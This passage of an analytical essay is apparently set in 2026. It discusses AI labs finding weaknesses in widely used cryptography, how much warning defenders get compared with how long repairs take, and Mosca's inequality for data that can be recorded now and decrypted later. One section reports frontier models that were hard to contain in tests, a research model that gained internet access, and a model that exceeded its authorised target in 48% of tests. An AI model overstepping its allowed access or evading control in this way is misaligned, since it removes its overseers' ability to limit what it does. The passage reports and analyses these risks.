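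The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which referred to them on 2 December when the National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe is imminent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, points out that the flaws were there all along and the ability to find them was new, which matters for the argument about jumps.

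This is close to the example of the locks. The two developers reached the discovery within months of each other, so neither had a decisive lead, as the gradual view would predict. But both could still be far ahead of the defences, because much of the internet they shared relied on the mathematics they had found to be weak.

The fact that two companies succeeded isn't reassuring either. If both found the same weakness, it may not be very hard for a third developer to find, and if they found different ones, there are probably more. The companies point out that American developers aren't the only ones doing research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

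Harmful use was the one condition not met. Both companies wanted the internet to survive, and they told the government before anyone else. A criminal group or a hostile state with the same models could have kept the discovery secret.

### OpenAI's pause and the model it shelved

The threat could also come from the model itself rather than from someone using it. Mills' sources described the strongest internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. The danger would then depend on how far the model's abilities exceed its developer's ability to monitor it, and a rival with an equally strong model may not be able to help.

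OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reversal was surprising because OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra had never done so. A good alignment result for one model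 is evidently weak evidence about the next, even within the same series.

OpenAI lost less ground by shelving the model than one might expect. At the trend rate, 11 days of progress adds half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or one point if the rate has doubled. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the next Astra model in November, about a month after the planned release of the shelved one. Anthropic took first place in the meantime, but OpenAI stayed close behind. A longer pause would be harder to accept, particularly for a company that expected its rivals to carry on.

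### Whether early warning gives defenders enough time

The hopeful view of these cases is that defenders get plenty of notice. Weaker models show what is coming, as Mythos Preview did in July. Developers and government institutes test new models before release, staged access gives defenders access first, and open-weight models take months to catch up. Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version comes first supports a similar conclusion.

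Warning time is useful only if it is long compared with repair time. Defenders are exposed for the repair time minus the warning time, which is the gap between when they learn of an ability and when attackers gain it. The table uses AISI's July estimate of the open-weight lag, four to seven months, as the warning time.

| Time needed for the repair | Exposure with 4 months' warning | Exposure with 7 months' warning |
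| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | none | none |
| 1 year | 8 months | 5 months |
| 5 years | 56 months | 53 months |

The warning leaves ample time for an ordinary software update if users install the update. Even a slightly longer warning would make almost no difference to a repair that takes five years.

Replacing vulnerable cryptography has usually been slow. NIST began looking for post-quantum algorithms in 2016, published the first finished standards in 2024, and proposed in a draft that year to retire the older public-key algorithms by 2035. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a function that programs use to check that data is authentic. Others demonstrated a practical attack in 2017, and NIST later set the end of 2030 as the deadline for phasing out SHA-1.

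Twelve years passed between the discovery of a weakness in SHA-1 and a practical attack, so a slow response did limited damage. AI could greatly shorten that interval, because the ability to find a weakness may also help turn it into an attack. Engineers would still have to replace the algorithm in bank systems, cars, medical devices and equipment that nobody has updated for years.

Defenders were also lucky in 2026. They had replacement standards ready because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, defenders would have had no finished standard to move to.

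A determined company can go much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. A rough calculation suggests that even this might be only just in time. It assumes that the unreleased models could find the weaknesses by October 2026, that public models are three months behind them, and that open-weight models are another three to seven months behind those. A model that anyone can download could then repeat the discovery between April and August 2027.

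That may be too pessimistic. Open-weight models lag further behind on private tests, and the discovery may have taken more computing power than most attackers can afford. But a searcher who knows that a weakness exists has good reason to keep looking, and a well-funded state wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight model.

Some damage can't be repaired at all, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Michele Mosca, a researcher in quantum computing, expressed the problem as an inequality. Data is at risk if

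x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the migration takes, and z is how long it will be before attackers can break the old cryptography. If medical records have to stay private for ten years and a hospital needs two years to migrate, the records are safe only if attackers need at least 12. Moving faster lowers y from two years to one, say, but it leaves the ten years unchanged, and no lead that one developer has over another comes close to that.
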